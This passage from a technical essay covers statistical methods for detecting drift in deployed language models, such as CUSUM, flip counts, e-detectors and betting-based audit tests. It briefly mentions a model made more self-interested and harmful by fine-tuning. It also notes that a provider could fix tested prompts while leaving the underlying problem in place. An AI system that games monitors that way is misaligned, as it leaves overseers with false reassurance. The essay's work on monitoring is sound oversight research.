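With ten groups of five tasks and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3. The fifty tasks carry as much information as about 17 independent ones, and the smallest fall detectable in a day rises from 20 points to 34. Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage.

Drawing several tasks from the same source makes the score noisier, and the size of the increase depends on how alike those tasks are. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared ways of choosing 100 school mathematics problems. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. Software tasks from the same code repository were much less alike. Drawing 40 of them from two repositories instead of at random from the whole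 benchmark raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 points to 9.0. Using the same tasks every night removes this source of noise because the difficulty of each template stays the same, but a broken software package can still make every task that uses it fail on the same night.

The value of running each task several times also depends on whether the set is fixed. Running each task in a fixed set four times instead of once halves the standard error. With newly drawn tasks, repetition doesn't reduce the variation that comes from which tasks are drawn, and Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14% for their median model. In that case, money is better spent on more new tasks than on repeat runs, unless writing and checking tasks costs much more than running them.

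Even on a fixed set of 500 tasks, detecting a small difference between two versions takes many runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, a team needs about nine full runs of each version to detect a 2-point difference with 80% power. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36 runs of each.

### Comparing task by task

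With a fixed set, the team can also compare results on the same task before and after a change. Let b be the number of tasks that the old version passed and the new one failed, and c the number that the old version failed and the new one passed. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the tasks on which the versions disagree. If neither version is better, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

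Suppose the pass count falls from 29 to 22 of 50 tasks because nine tasks went from pass to fail and two from fail to pass. If the team treats the two scores as independent, the 14-point fall is 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a fall that large about 8% of the time. McNemar's test uses only the 11 tasks whose results changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, nine or more of the 11 would go from pass to fail 3.3% of the time. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this one-sided test on benchmarks with more than 20,000 questions in total and could attribute a drop of only 0.3 points to a real loss of accuracy.

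McNemar's test does not detect changes that cancel, however, because it depends only on the imbalance between b and c. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found a case in which compressing a model changed 17.17% of its answers on a 198-question test from right to wrong and another 17.17% from wrong to right. A third of the results had changed, but accuracy was identical and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 1, meaning no evidence of a difference in accuracy. Counting the flips, b + c, does detect such changes. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) had already proposed this count in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* as a measure of what compression does to a model.

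An unchanged model also flips some answers, so the flip count needs its own baseline. The expected number of flips between two nights is twice the sum of p_i(1 − p_i), which is five for the set with ten uncertain tasks. Eighteen flips, nine each way, would leave the pass rate unchanged, but at most ten could come from the uncertain tasks, so at least eight would have to come from tasks that had always given the same result.

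The normal flip rate varies a lot between set-ups. Kübler and colleagues saw 1.3% of scores flip when they simply repeated a run, and up to 2.8% when they changed the hardware or serving software. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks flipped between two runs of the same model at temperature zero. Kübler and colleagues object to using flips as a sign of degradation, and they have a good example: one compressed model flipped 8.7% of its scores with no loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and was clearly worse. Their objection is sound if the question is whether the model has got worse. A team that wants to know whether it has changed at all can still use the flip count, provided it has measured the normal rate on its own tasks. (A few tasks may flip simply because their answers depend on the calendar date.)

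Even when a model's average improves, some of its answers can flip from right to wrong, which matters to customers who rely on those cases. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models as graders of search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, training on harmful advice made a model more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests. A single score over several kinds of question would not have shown this change either. However, splitting the results by kind of question increases the chance of a false alarm, because each extra series can trigger one. Kübler and colleagues allow for this by comparing the largest drop on any one benchmark with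 the largest drop in simulations where nothing has changed.

Their advice to remove tasks that never flip needs care in long-term monitoring. In their example, 5,604 of 12,032 questions never changed result in ten deliberately noisy runs. Removing them would have cut the number of questions almost in half, but missed about 14% of the flips that occurred when the model was later compressed. A task that has passed every night for months adds almost no noise, so if it starts failing, that is unusually strong evidence of a shift.

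### Behaviour that appears once in a thousand prompts

Many harmful behaviours are too rare for any of this to help much. Suppose the team sends 50 ordinary prompts a day and the share of harmful answers rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The information per prompt, in the sense of the previous section, is

0.003 × log(0.003/0.001) + 0.997 × log(0.997/0.999) ≈ 0.0013

Fifty prompts give about 0.065 a day, compared with 0.5 a day for a 7-point fall in the pass rate. With one false alarm in 930 days, the simple delay formula gives 6.8/0.065, or about 105 days. As before, this overstates the delay. A numerical solution for a CUSUM with exactly that false-alarm rate gives an average delay of about 45 days. Even after the rate of harmful answers has tripled, the sample will contain no harmful answers in about a third of all weeks.

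For a service that answers a million such prompts a day, the rise means 2,000 extra harmful answers daily, or about 90,000 before the alarm. A small test can therefore miss a behaviour that occurs many times a day in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for models that seem safe in a small trial and then answer billions of requests.

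The most direct way to shorten the delay is to test more prompts each day. With 5,000 prompts a day, the simple formula gives a delay of about one day, but testing costs a hundred times as much, and a person or an automatic judge has to grade every answer. Grading errors can then make the shift much harder to detect. If an automatic judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a tripling of the true rate raises the measured rate only from 1.1% to 1.3%, and each prompt provides only about an eighth as much information.

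Targeted prompts, chosen because they tend to bring out the behaviour, can detect a change with far fewer tests. If they produce the behaviour 10% of the time and the change triples that to 30%, 50 prompts carry 7.7 units of information a day, more than a hundred times as much as the ordinary ones, and the alarm should come within a day or two. But the results don't show how often ordinary users encounter the behaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary prompts preserve the true frequency but are too imprecise when the behaviour is rare. Targeted prompts can also miss a change that affects only other requests, and a provider may fix the responses to the tested prompts without fixing the underlying problem.

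*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found some prompts that produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts, which makes them hard to test even one at a time. Its method estimates the probability of a harmful answer with 5% of the samples that plain repetition requires. The method works partly by steering the model towards the harmful behaviour, which usually requires access to the model's internals that customers of a hosted service don't have.

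## Why do alarms go off when the model has not changed?

On an unchanged model, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises a false alarm about once in 930 days. That figure holds only if the daily results are independent, the baseline is exactly right and the team runs a single test. Real monitoring seldom meets all three conditions. Most remedies make the team wait longer to detect a real change.

### Bad days that come in runs

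In *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) attribute autocorrelation to how often measurements are taken. A disturbance takes time to fade, and it affects every measurement taken before it does. Results from hourly tests of a hosted model will therefore tend to be more correlated than results from daily tests.

A simple model of this is z_t = φz_{t−1} + e_t, where z_t is the day's shortfall in standard errors, φ is the correlation between neighbouring days and e_t is fresh noise. Single days vary as much as before, but bad days now come in runs, and CUSUM adds them up. Over n independent days the variance of the sum is n. With correlation it approaches

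n × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

which is 3n for φ = 0.5.

Siegmund's formula, rescaled for a tripled variance, gives an average time to false alarm of 42 days. This is too short because the variance triples only in the long run. A five-day sum has a variance of about 11, rather than the 15 that tripling would give, and many false alarms build up within a week or two. Allowing for this raises the average to roughly 100 days, which is still about nine times as many false alarms as the team planned for.

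The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. Raising h from 5 to about 11 gets back to 930 days, but it increases the average delay in detecting a 7-point fall from 10 days to about 24. A Virginia Tech thesis, *EWMA and CUSUM control charts in the presence of correlation*, provides tables for choosing such thresholds. Its model combines an underlying level that wanders from day to day with measurement error, which suits test scores quite well.

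The team can also model the correlation and run CUSUM on what is left over, the residuals r_t = z_t − φz_{t−1}. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, show that if φ is known and constant, the likelihood ratio for the residuals is the same as for independent data. They call the correlation "completely irrelevant" in this case, but it still makes a fall harder to detect. Larsen and colleagues point out that a step in the level shows in full only in the first residual. A 7-point fall lowers the first residual by 7 points and every later one by only 3.5, because the calculation subtracts half of the previous day's shortfall, which by then includes the fall. The residuals have a standard error of about 6 points, so after the first day the team is looking for a fall of 0.58 standard errors instead of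 1. With k and h reset for this smaller fall, the delay is a little over three weeks.

Both remedies take about equally long to detect a shift because correlated days carry less information. A 7-point fall gives 0.5 units of information a day when the days are independent and 0.17 when φ = 0.5, and no chart can recover the difference. Charting residuals also requires a good estimate of φ, and an estimate from sixty days of baseline data has an error of about 0.11. If the team uses 0.4 when the true value is 0.5, some correlation remains in the residuals, and the average time to a false alarm drops from 930 days to roughly 300.

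Averaging over longer batches reduces the correlation between successive values without having to model it. When the day-to-day correlation is φ = 0.5, weekly averages have a correlation of only about 0.12 with the week before. However, the test can then raise an alarm only once a week, and it again takes about three weeks to catch a 7-point fall, or longer if the fall comes early in a week.

Some series have correlations too complicated for a simple formula. Mathieu, von Sachs and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data*, faced this with sunspot counts from many observatories, which are noisy, correlated and full of gaps. They fix k first and then find h by block resampling:

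1. Take results from a period when nothing was wrong, and cut out overlapping blocks of consecutive days.
2. Draw blocks at random and join them into a long artificial series.
3. Run CUSUM on many such series and record the average time to false alarm.
4. Raise or lower h until that average matches the target.

Drawing blocks of consecutive days instead of single days keeps the correlation within each block. Drawing single days is enough if the days are independent, even if they are not normally distributed, and *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) sets thresholds that way. The blocks have to be longer than a typical run of bad days, and the baseline has to contain many blocks. Two months of results contain only eight separate week-long blocks. If the worst spell in those two months was mild, every artificial series will be mild too,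 and the threshold will be too low.

### A baseline that is slightly wrong

The team estimates the true pass rate of 58% by averaging over a baseline period. With ten independent days, the standard error of that average is 1/√10, or about 0.32, of the daily standard error (2.2 points). If the estimate is too high by that amount, every ordinary day looks 0.32 daily standard errors worse than it is, which has the same effect as lowering k from 0.5 to 0.18. By Siegmund's formula, the average time to false alarm then drops to about 95 days. About one team in six with a ten-day baseline will overestimate the pass rate by at least this much.

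An equal error in the other direction is harder to notice. It reduces false alarms to about one every 48 years, but a 7-point fall then takes 20 days to detect instead of 10.

If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten days has a standard error about 0.51 times that of a single day, compared with 0.32 if the days were independent. Correlation therefore increases the error that comes from averaging only a few days.

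Errors in the estimated spread have the same effect. If the team's figure for the daily standard error is 20% too low, false alarms occur about every 180 days. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a worked example from a 1998 textbook by Hawkins and Olwell, in which using an estimated variance made the true time to false alarm differ from the intended time by two orders of magnitude.

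Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied a CUSUM that would run for an average of 100 observations before a false alarm if its baseline were exact. They found that error in estimating the baseline still had a substantial effect with 1,000 baseline observations. By Siegmund's formula, a baseline of that length leaves about a one-in-six chance that the true average is below 86.

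A team cannot correct for an inaccurate baseline by choosing a threshold that makes the time to false alarm right on average over all the baselines it could have drawn, because a few lucky baselines dominate that average. Suppose two teams have ten-day baselines, one a standard error too high and the other a standard error too low. The first team averages 95 days to a false alarm and the second about 17,600. The mean of the two is almost 9,000 days, so the correction would lower the threshold and give the first team even more false alarms. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) treats the difference between performance with one particular baseline and performance averaged over many as central to the subject.

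Gandy and Kvaløy choose the threshold so that a stated share of teams, say 90%, get at least the time to false alarm they asked for. They resample the baseline many times, see how far the threshold moves from sample to sample, and add a margin. For the running example, Siegmund's formula gives a good idea of the result when only the average is uncertain:

| Days of baseline | Time to false alarm if the baseline is one standard error too high | Threshold that gives 90% of teams at least 930 days | Delay for a 7-point fall at that threshold, if the baseline is right |
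|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 days | 14.8 | 30 days |
| 30 | 224 days | 8.1 | 17 days |
| 100 | 415 days | 6.3 | 13 days |
| 300 | 581 days | 5.7 | 12 days |

Gandy and Kvaløy call the added delay modest, which is fair for a 100-day baseline, where it is about three days, but with a ten-day baseline the delay triples. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) also recommends at least 100 baseline samples where the false-alarm rate has to be guaranteed. Its own figures suggest that a small baseline does less harm, since with 25 samples the average time to false alarm was 24 to 31 against a target of 30. But the chart is for short production runs, and an error in the baseline does less harm when the target is 30 than when it is 930, because the time to false alarm grows exponentially with k.

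The model may change while the team is still collecting a long baseline. If the noise comes only from the limited number of tasks, the team can instead run 500 tasks a day for ten days, which gives as precise an average as 50 tasks a day for 100 days. This requires more runs per day at the start but does not add to the detection delay later. Running more tasks per day does not reduce noise from disturbances that affect a whole day, because the baseline still covers only ten days.

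### Many tests at once

A team that runs 15 evaluations on each of five models has 75 metric series. If each series has its own CUSUM that averages 930 days between false alarms, and the series are independent, the team will get a false alarm about every 12 days (930/75). The same arithmetic applies to public monitors that track many models, such as AI Stupid Level.

To bring the whole set back to one false alarm in 930 days, each CUSUM must average about 70,000 days between false alarms. That takes a threshold of about 9.3, which raises the delay in detecting a 7-point fall from 10 days to 19. The increase is fairly small considering that there are 75 times as many tests. If the series are correlated, for example because they share tasks or a provider, the false alarms cluster together, and this threshold is stricter than it needs to be.

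Running an ordinary significance test every night causes a similar problem even with a single series. In *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020) give the chance of no false alarms in w independent tests as (1 − α)^w, where α is each test's false-alarm probability. With α = 5%, that chance falls to 49% after two weeks of nightly tests. In earlier work, they had repeatedly tested overlapping windows of data without correcting for the repetition.

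Ackerman and colleagues also cite a warning that one false alarm in every 100 observations may be too many, and that a rate as low as one in 5,000 may be needed for alarms to be trustworthy. This is because real changes are rare. If a model changes once a year, a nightly test at the 5% level gives about 18 false alarms for each real change. The CUSUM that averages 930 days between false alarms gives about 0.4. The next section describes tests that stay valid when the data are checked repeatedly.

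*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured false alarms under continuous monitoring. It compared five common detectors, each of which checks a new batch of data against a reference batch:

- the population stability index (PSI), which compares two histograms
- the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions
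- maximum mean discrepancy and least-squares density difference, two measures of the distance between distributions
- adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell the two batches apart

PSI gave frequent false alarms on small batches and became much steadier above about 200 samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the two distance measures fluctuated at every batch size but were more reliable than PSI when data were scarce. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, reduced false alarms but often caused the tests to miss more real changes.

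PSI can raise false alarms on small batches because people usually compare it with fixed limits, often 0.1 for a moderate shift and 0.25 for a large one, whatever the batch size. With ten histogram bins and a large reference batch, an unchanged source gives an average PSI of about 9/n for a batch of n. That is 0.045 for n = 200 but 0.18 for n = 50, which is above the limit for a moderate shift. A team with 50 results a night should either pool several nights or set the limit from its own unchanged data.

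### Checking the false-alarm rate against real records

All the figures so far come from formulas. A team that has kept records from periods when the model did not change can also run its test on them and see how long it takes to raise an alarm, but most records end before any alarm comes. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (Miyagawa and Ebihara, 2026) proposes an estimate called KM-ARL, which borrows the method doctors use to estimate survival times when many patients are still alive at the end of a study. It treats each record as a patient and a false alarm as a death.

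Suppose a team has five records. The test raises false alarms on day 40 of one and day 100 of another, and the other three end on days 60, 120 and 200 without an alarm. The usual estimate averages only the records with alarms and gives 70 days. KM-ARL first estimates S(t), the probability of getting past day t without an alarm:

- up to day 40, S = 1
- on day 40, one of five records raises an alarm, so S falls to 4/5 = 0.8
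- on day 100, one of the three records still running raises an alarm, so S falls to 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53

The average time to false alarm is the area under this curve. Up to day 200, where the longest record ends, the area is 40 × 1 + 60 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.53, or about 141 days.

This is twice the usual estimate and still too low, because S is still above zero at day 200, where the calculation stops. Miyagawa and Ebihara prove that cutting records short never biases this estimate upward, and never biases it more than the usual estimate. The other bias, from having only a few records, shrinks exponentially as the number of records grows. The proof assumes that the length of a record is independent of when the alarm would have come, which is reasonable for a sequential test that uses no future data.

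KM-ARL does not extrapolate beyond the longest record, which matters a great deal for a well-designed monitor. If the true average is 930 days and no record is longer than a year, the estimate will be around 300 days however many records there are. The team could instead divide the total days watched by the number of false alarms, which gives 520/2 = 260 days in the example. This method does extrapolate, but it assumes that the chance of a false alarm is the same every day, which is a good approximation once a CUSUM has been running for a few weeks. KM-ARL is better for detectors whose false alarms follow no known pattern, or when many records are long compared with the average being estimated.

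### Noise mistaken for overnight drift

A team can also get a false alarm by underestimating how much an unchanged model's outputs vary. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, made this mistake and then corrected it. They wanted to use a hosted language model as a judge to rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem. They decided in advance that when they resent 100 identical requests at least 24 hours later, at least 99 had to return exactly the same ranking. Only 78 did. The model's name and everything else they recorded about the service had stayed the same, and they called the effect "overnight drift".

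The name assumed that the night had caused the difference. To test this, Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Two runs on the same day agreed on a median of 80.5% of rankings, and two runs on different days agreed on 80.0%. When they repeated the test over five more days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. The original 78% was well within the range for a single day, so they withdrew the name. Models from four providers, tested in the same way, had same-day agreement between 74% and 88%, and each model's agreement across days was almost the same as its same-day agreement.

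The likely cause is that shared servers process requests in batches. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order gives a slightly different total. This usually does not affect the answer, but if two possible next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word. This is one reason results vary even at temperature zero, and the effect depends on what other customers are sending at that moment.

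Zhu and Zhang tested this explanation on a model running on their own hardware, with software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. On a quiet server, 98.7% of well-formed rankings agreed between runs. With eight other streams of requests running, agreement fell to 89.3%, only slightly better than the 87.9% for the best hosted service. Heavy load can therefore cause disagreement on this scale. However, the experiment covered one model on one set-up, and it does not prove that load causes the disagreement at the commercial providers. Self-hosting is also only a partial remedy, since some rankings differed between runs even on the quiet server.

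The size of the disagreement depends heavily on how it is measured. A ranking of ten counts as different if any two neighbours swap, and many of these candidates were almost equally good. But in the original 100 replays, the top choice was the same 95% of the time, and 98.6% of pairs of candidates kept their order. A pass rate on coding tasks would probably be much steadier than an exact ranking.

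Suppose a team logs how many of 100 rankings match a stored set, and assumes a baseline of 99% with a standard error of 1 point. A normal night at 80% is then 19 standard errors below the baseline, and any CUSUM will raise an alarm at once. If the team first repeats the test several times in one afternoon, it will find that the baseline is about 80% and avoid this alarm. Zhu and Zhang had attempted nearly 53,000 requests before they ran the trial that showed their threshold was unreachable, and that trial cost about 3 yuan. To keep an exact ranking as the measure, they suggest combining several answers to each request. In a simulation where each ranking combined five answers, two sets of rankings agreed 98% of the time, but this took five times as many requests.

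Same-day repeats can miss variation between days. During the five-day repeat, same-day agreement ranged from 78% to 82.5%, and nothing Zhu and Zhang had recorded predicted the worst day. A disturbance that affects a whole day does not change how much individual tasks vary within a night, so a standard error calculated from those tasks alone will miss it. In the fixed set of 50 tasks from the previous section, the nightly standard error was 3.2 points. If the true pass rate also varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 2 points, the real standard error is about 3.8, and a CUSUM that still uses 3.2 gives a false alarm about every 250 days instead of every 930. The team should therefore check its calculated standard error against how much the nightly totals actually vary, though it needs a few months of totals to do this with any precision.

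## What if the size of the change and the baseline are unknown?

To set up a CUSUM, the team must supply a baseline pass rate and the size of the fall it most wants to catch. It seldom knows the true baseline or how large the actual fall will be. Its baseline of 58% is an estimate from a limited number of days, and the next update could lower the pass rate by 2 points or 20. Several tests work without one or both of these numbers.

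### Searching over sizes as well as dates

CUSUM searches over every date on which a change could have started, but assumes a single size. The generalised likelihood ratio test, or GLR, searches over sizes too. Let S_w be the sum of the last w daily shortfalls, in standard errors. For a fall of μ standard errors that began w days ago, the log-likelihood ratio is μS_w − wμ²/2. This is largest when μ is the average shortfall over those days, S_w/w, and its value is then S_w²/(2w). The test statistic is therefore

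G_t = the maximum, over every w with a positive S_w, of S_w²/(2w)

In the earlier ten-day example, the maximum is at w = 7. The last seven shortfalls add up to 6.57, so G = 6.57²/14 = 3.08. The test therefore estimates that a fall of 6.6 points began on day 4. The true fall was 7 points and began on day 5.

Because the test tries many sizes, chance has more ways to produce a high value, and the threshold has to rise to compensate. For one false alarm in 930 days it is about 6.1, compared with 5 for a CUSUM tuned to a 7-point fall. Standard approximations for normal data give these average delays at that false-alarm rate:

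| Test | 4-point fall | 7-point fall | 14-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM tuned to 7 points | 29 days | 10 days | 3.9 days |
| CUSUM tuned to 14 points | 57 days | 14 days | 3.3 days |
| GLR | 32 days | 12 days | 3.5 days |

GLR is never the fastest of the three here, but it is always close. Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021) warn in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* that CUSUM can have almost no power against changes less than half the size it assumes. Such a change is smaller than the allowance k, so the sum still tends to fall each day. In theory, GLR is asymptotically optimal for every size of change (*Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator*, 2024), whereas each CUSUM is optimal for only one.

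A second version of GLR also estimates the baseline. It compares the best fit with one change to the best fit with none. With m days before the supposed change and w days after it, the statistic is

½ × [mw/(m + w)] × (difference between the two averages)²

With m = 60 days of data before the change and w = 20 days after it, mw/(m + w) = 15, so the comparison is only as precise as 15 days measured against an exactly known baseline. This number can't exceed m, however long the team waits. If a 4-point fall comes after only 20 days, the statistic levels off at about 3.3, which is far too low to raise an alarm, so the test will probably never detect the fall.

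Romano and colleagues simulated changes after 100,000 observations and compared this version with one that uses a fixed baseline estimated from training data. With little training data, re-estimating the baseline was clearly better. When there was about as much training data as pre-change data, the fixed baseline was better at finding very small changes.

GLR used to take a lot of computation because, unlike CUSUM, it can't simply update one running number with each new result. A common shortcut is to search only the last W days, but the best W depends on the unknown size of the change. Romano and colleagues introduced FOCuS, an algorithm that searches every window exactly. It discards dates that can no longer give the maximum, and on average fewer than 15 candidates remain after a million observations. A team with one result a day can try every date, but the reduced computation matters if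 it scores every request.

### Adding up the dates

The Shiryaev–Roberts test, introduced earlier, adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting dates. With L_t for the day's likelihood ratio, its recursion is

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × L_t, starting from R_0 = 0

The idea grew out of Albert Shiryaev's 1963 work, which treated the date of the change as random, with the same small chance of a change each day. The test still needs a baseline and an assumed size for the change, but its threshold is easy to choose without simulation or tables. While the model is unchanged, L_t averages exactly 1, so R_t grows by one unit a day on average, and the average value of R at the alarm equals the average number of days until the alarm. If the threshold is 930, R is at least 930 at the alarm, so the average time to a false alarm is at least 930 days.

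The bound is somewhat loose, because R usually jumps past the threshold. For a 7-point fall in the running example, a threshold of about 520 already gives 930 days. With the results used earlier, R is 94 on day 10, 241 on day 11 and 815 on day 12, so the alarm goes off on the same day as CUSUM's.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the delay of the Shiryaev–Roberts test as the familiar (log γ)/I plus a constant. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) discusses the test for a monitor that restarts after each false alarm and meets a real change only after a long time. In that setting, which describes a nightly evaluation well, Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest average delay.

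### A probability for every date

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, replace the single statistic with a set of probabilities. The run length r is the number of results since the last change. Each day the method updates the probability of every possible run length, using a hazard H, the assumed daily chance of a change:

1. For each run length r, calculate π_r, the probability of today's result given the earlier results in that run.
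2. Multiply the old probability of r by π_r and by 1 − H. This is the weight of the run continuing to r + 1.
3. Multiply the old probability of r by π_r and by H, and add up the results over all r. This is the weight of a change, which returns the run length to zero.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they sum to 1.

The method estimates the level of each run from that run's results, so it doesn't require a fixed baseline or a specified change size. It does require the hazard and a prior distribution for the level after a change. It also assumes that results within a run are independent and come from the same distribution.

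The result depends heavily on the assumed hazard. Suppose the baseline is well established and the team expects any new level to be within about 7 points of it. On day 12 of the worked example, the probability that a change has happened in those twelve days is about 32% if the team assumed one change a year, and about 86% if it assumed one a month. In both cases, if there was a change, days 4 and 5 are the most likely starting dates, at about 20% each. None of the other tests so far shows the uncertainty about the date as directly.

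Adams and MacKay give no bound on false alarms. Their probabilities are correct if the prior is correct, but the team has to choose its own alarm rule, such as a 90% probability of a change in the last two weeks, and then measure how often that rule raises an alarm on unchanged data. Adams and MacKay tested their method on drilling measurements, share prices and coal-mine disasters, and mostly judged by eye that drops in the run length matched visible jumps or known events.

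### Betting against "no change"

A newer family of tests is based on betting. A hypothetical bookmaker takes bets on whether the model will pass each coding task, at odds that are fair if the model still passes 58% of the time. A winning one-unit bet pays 1/0.42, or 2.38 units, on a failure and 1/0.58, or 1.72 units, on a pass.

A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and suspects that the pass rate has dropped to 51%. She puts 49% of her money on failure and 51% on a pass. A failed task then multiplies her wealth by 0.49/0.42 = 1.17, and a passed task multiplies it by 0.51/0.58 = 0.88. If the model has not changed, the average multiplier is

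0.42 × (0.49/0.42) + 0.58 × (0.51/0.58) = 1

so she can't expect to gain. If the rate really is 51%, her wealth typically doubles about every day and a half. The logarithms of the two multipliers are the weights in the pass/fail CUSUM.

Her wealth measures evidence of a change because she is unlikely to get rich on fair bets. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the bets are fair and her wealth never goes below zero, the chance that she ever multiplies her starting money by 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose she starts with 1 unit and stops as soon as she has 20. Because the bets are fair, her average final wealth can't exceed 1. If she reached 20 with probability p, that average would be at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. The team can therefore check her wealth after every task for as long as it likes, and if the model hasn't changed, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most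 5%.

An e-process is a running measure of evidence for a change. It is never negative, and if the model has not changed, its average is at most 1 whenever the team decides to stop. The team doesn't need to know the size of the change. It can spread weight across several possible sizes or estimate the size from past results, as long as it does so before seeing the next result. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) breaks this rule when it picks the best-fitting size afterwards, and *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) points out that taking the maximum over sizes does not in general keep the average at or below 1.

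### A new bettor every day

A single bettor is poorly placed to catch a late change, for the same reason as a plain sum with no reset: she loses money for as long as the model is unchanged. The solution that Shin and colleagues propose is to send in a new bettor with one unit every day and to track either their combined wealth or the wealth of the richest. The first gives a Shiryaev–Roberts test and the second a CUSUM:

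M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × L_t, or M_t = max(1, M_{t−1}) × L_t

"E-detectors: A Nonparametric Framework for Sequential Change Detection" lets L_t be the result of any bet that is fair or worse for the bettor when nothing has changed, so it need not be a likelihood ratio. The resulting statistic is called an e-detector. If nothing has changed, its average value at any stopping time is at most the average stopping time, because one unit is added each day and the bets can't increase the total on average. An alarm at 1/α therefore gives an average time to false alarm of at least 1/α, by the argument used above for Shiryaev–Roberts. At the same threshold, the bettors' combined wealth always triggers the alarm at least as early as the richest bettor's wealth, so the paper recommends using the sum when there is no good way to calculate a tighter threshold.

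This method lets the team assume less. In the version for passes and failures, the days don't have to be independent, nor the pass rate constant. To detect a fall, the team only has to assume that, given everything observed so far, an unchanged model's chance of a pass never drops below the baseline. Shin and colleagues illustrated the method with the winning margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that margins never exceed 80 points and that the Cavaliers' expected margin while they were weak was −1 or worse. With a threshold of 1,000, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

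This generality makes the test slower to detect a change than one tuned to a known distribution, because the threshold has to limit false alarms for every unchanged process the team allows. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the method to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same family.

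### An average time or a lifetime chance

CUSUM and e-detectors limit how often false alarms occur on average, but either will eventually raise one if it runs forever. If false alarms average one every 930 days, the chance of at least one in the first year is about a third. A single bettor's test instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

With the lifetime guarantee, detection takes longer the later the change comes. A team can get this guarantee from an e-detector by giving each day's bettor a smaller starting sum, so that the sums total no more than 1. Suppose the bettor on day j starts with 1/(j(j + 1)). If the change comes on day 10, that day's bettor must multiply her money by about 2,200 to reach 20. For a 7-point fall, this takes 15 days by the simple delay formula, which somewhat overestimates the delay. If the change comes on day 300, the bettor must multiply her money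 by 1.8 million, which takes 29 days. An e-detector with a threshold of 930 takes 14 days by the same formula, whenever the change comes.

It makes sense to control the average time between false alarms for a nightly test where each one takes up an hour of an engineer's time and the monitor then restarts. A lifetime bound on the chance of any false alarm is more suitable when even one would do serious harm, for example by leading a regulator to withdraw a certificate or a customer to cancel a contract. It also suits an audit with a fixed end. *CURA* (2026) shows the drawback of such a bound on real runs of AI agents that operate computers. Replacing CUSUM with a betting test kept false alarms to 9.7% of successful runs, within the 10% limit, and gave earlier alarms, but caught fewer failures.

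### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting directly to language models. Their test sends each prompt to an original model and to the current one, and a function scores the answers b and b′ between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε. With a tolerance of ε = 0, any change counts, while a larger ε lets small changes pass.

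A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, learns which scores are more typical of the original model. Each new prompt multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

If the models behave alike, the two φ terms cancel on average. Dividing by e^ε removes the profit the bettor could make from a difference within the tolerance. The test reports a change when the bettor's wealth reaches 20, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm over the test's lifetime.

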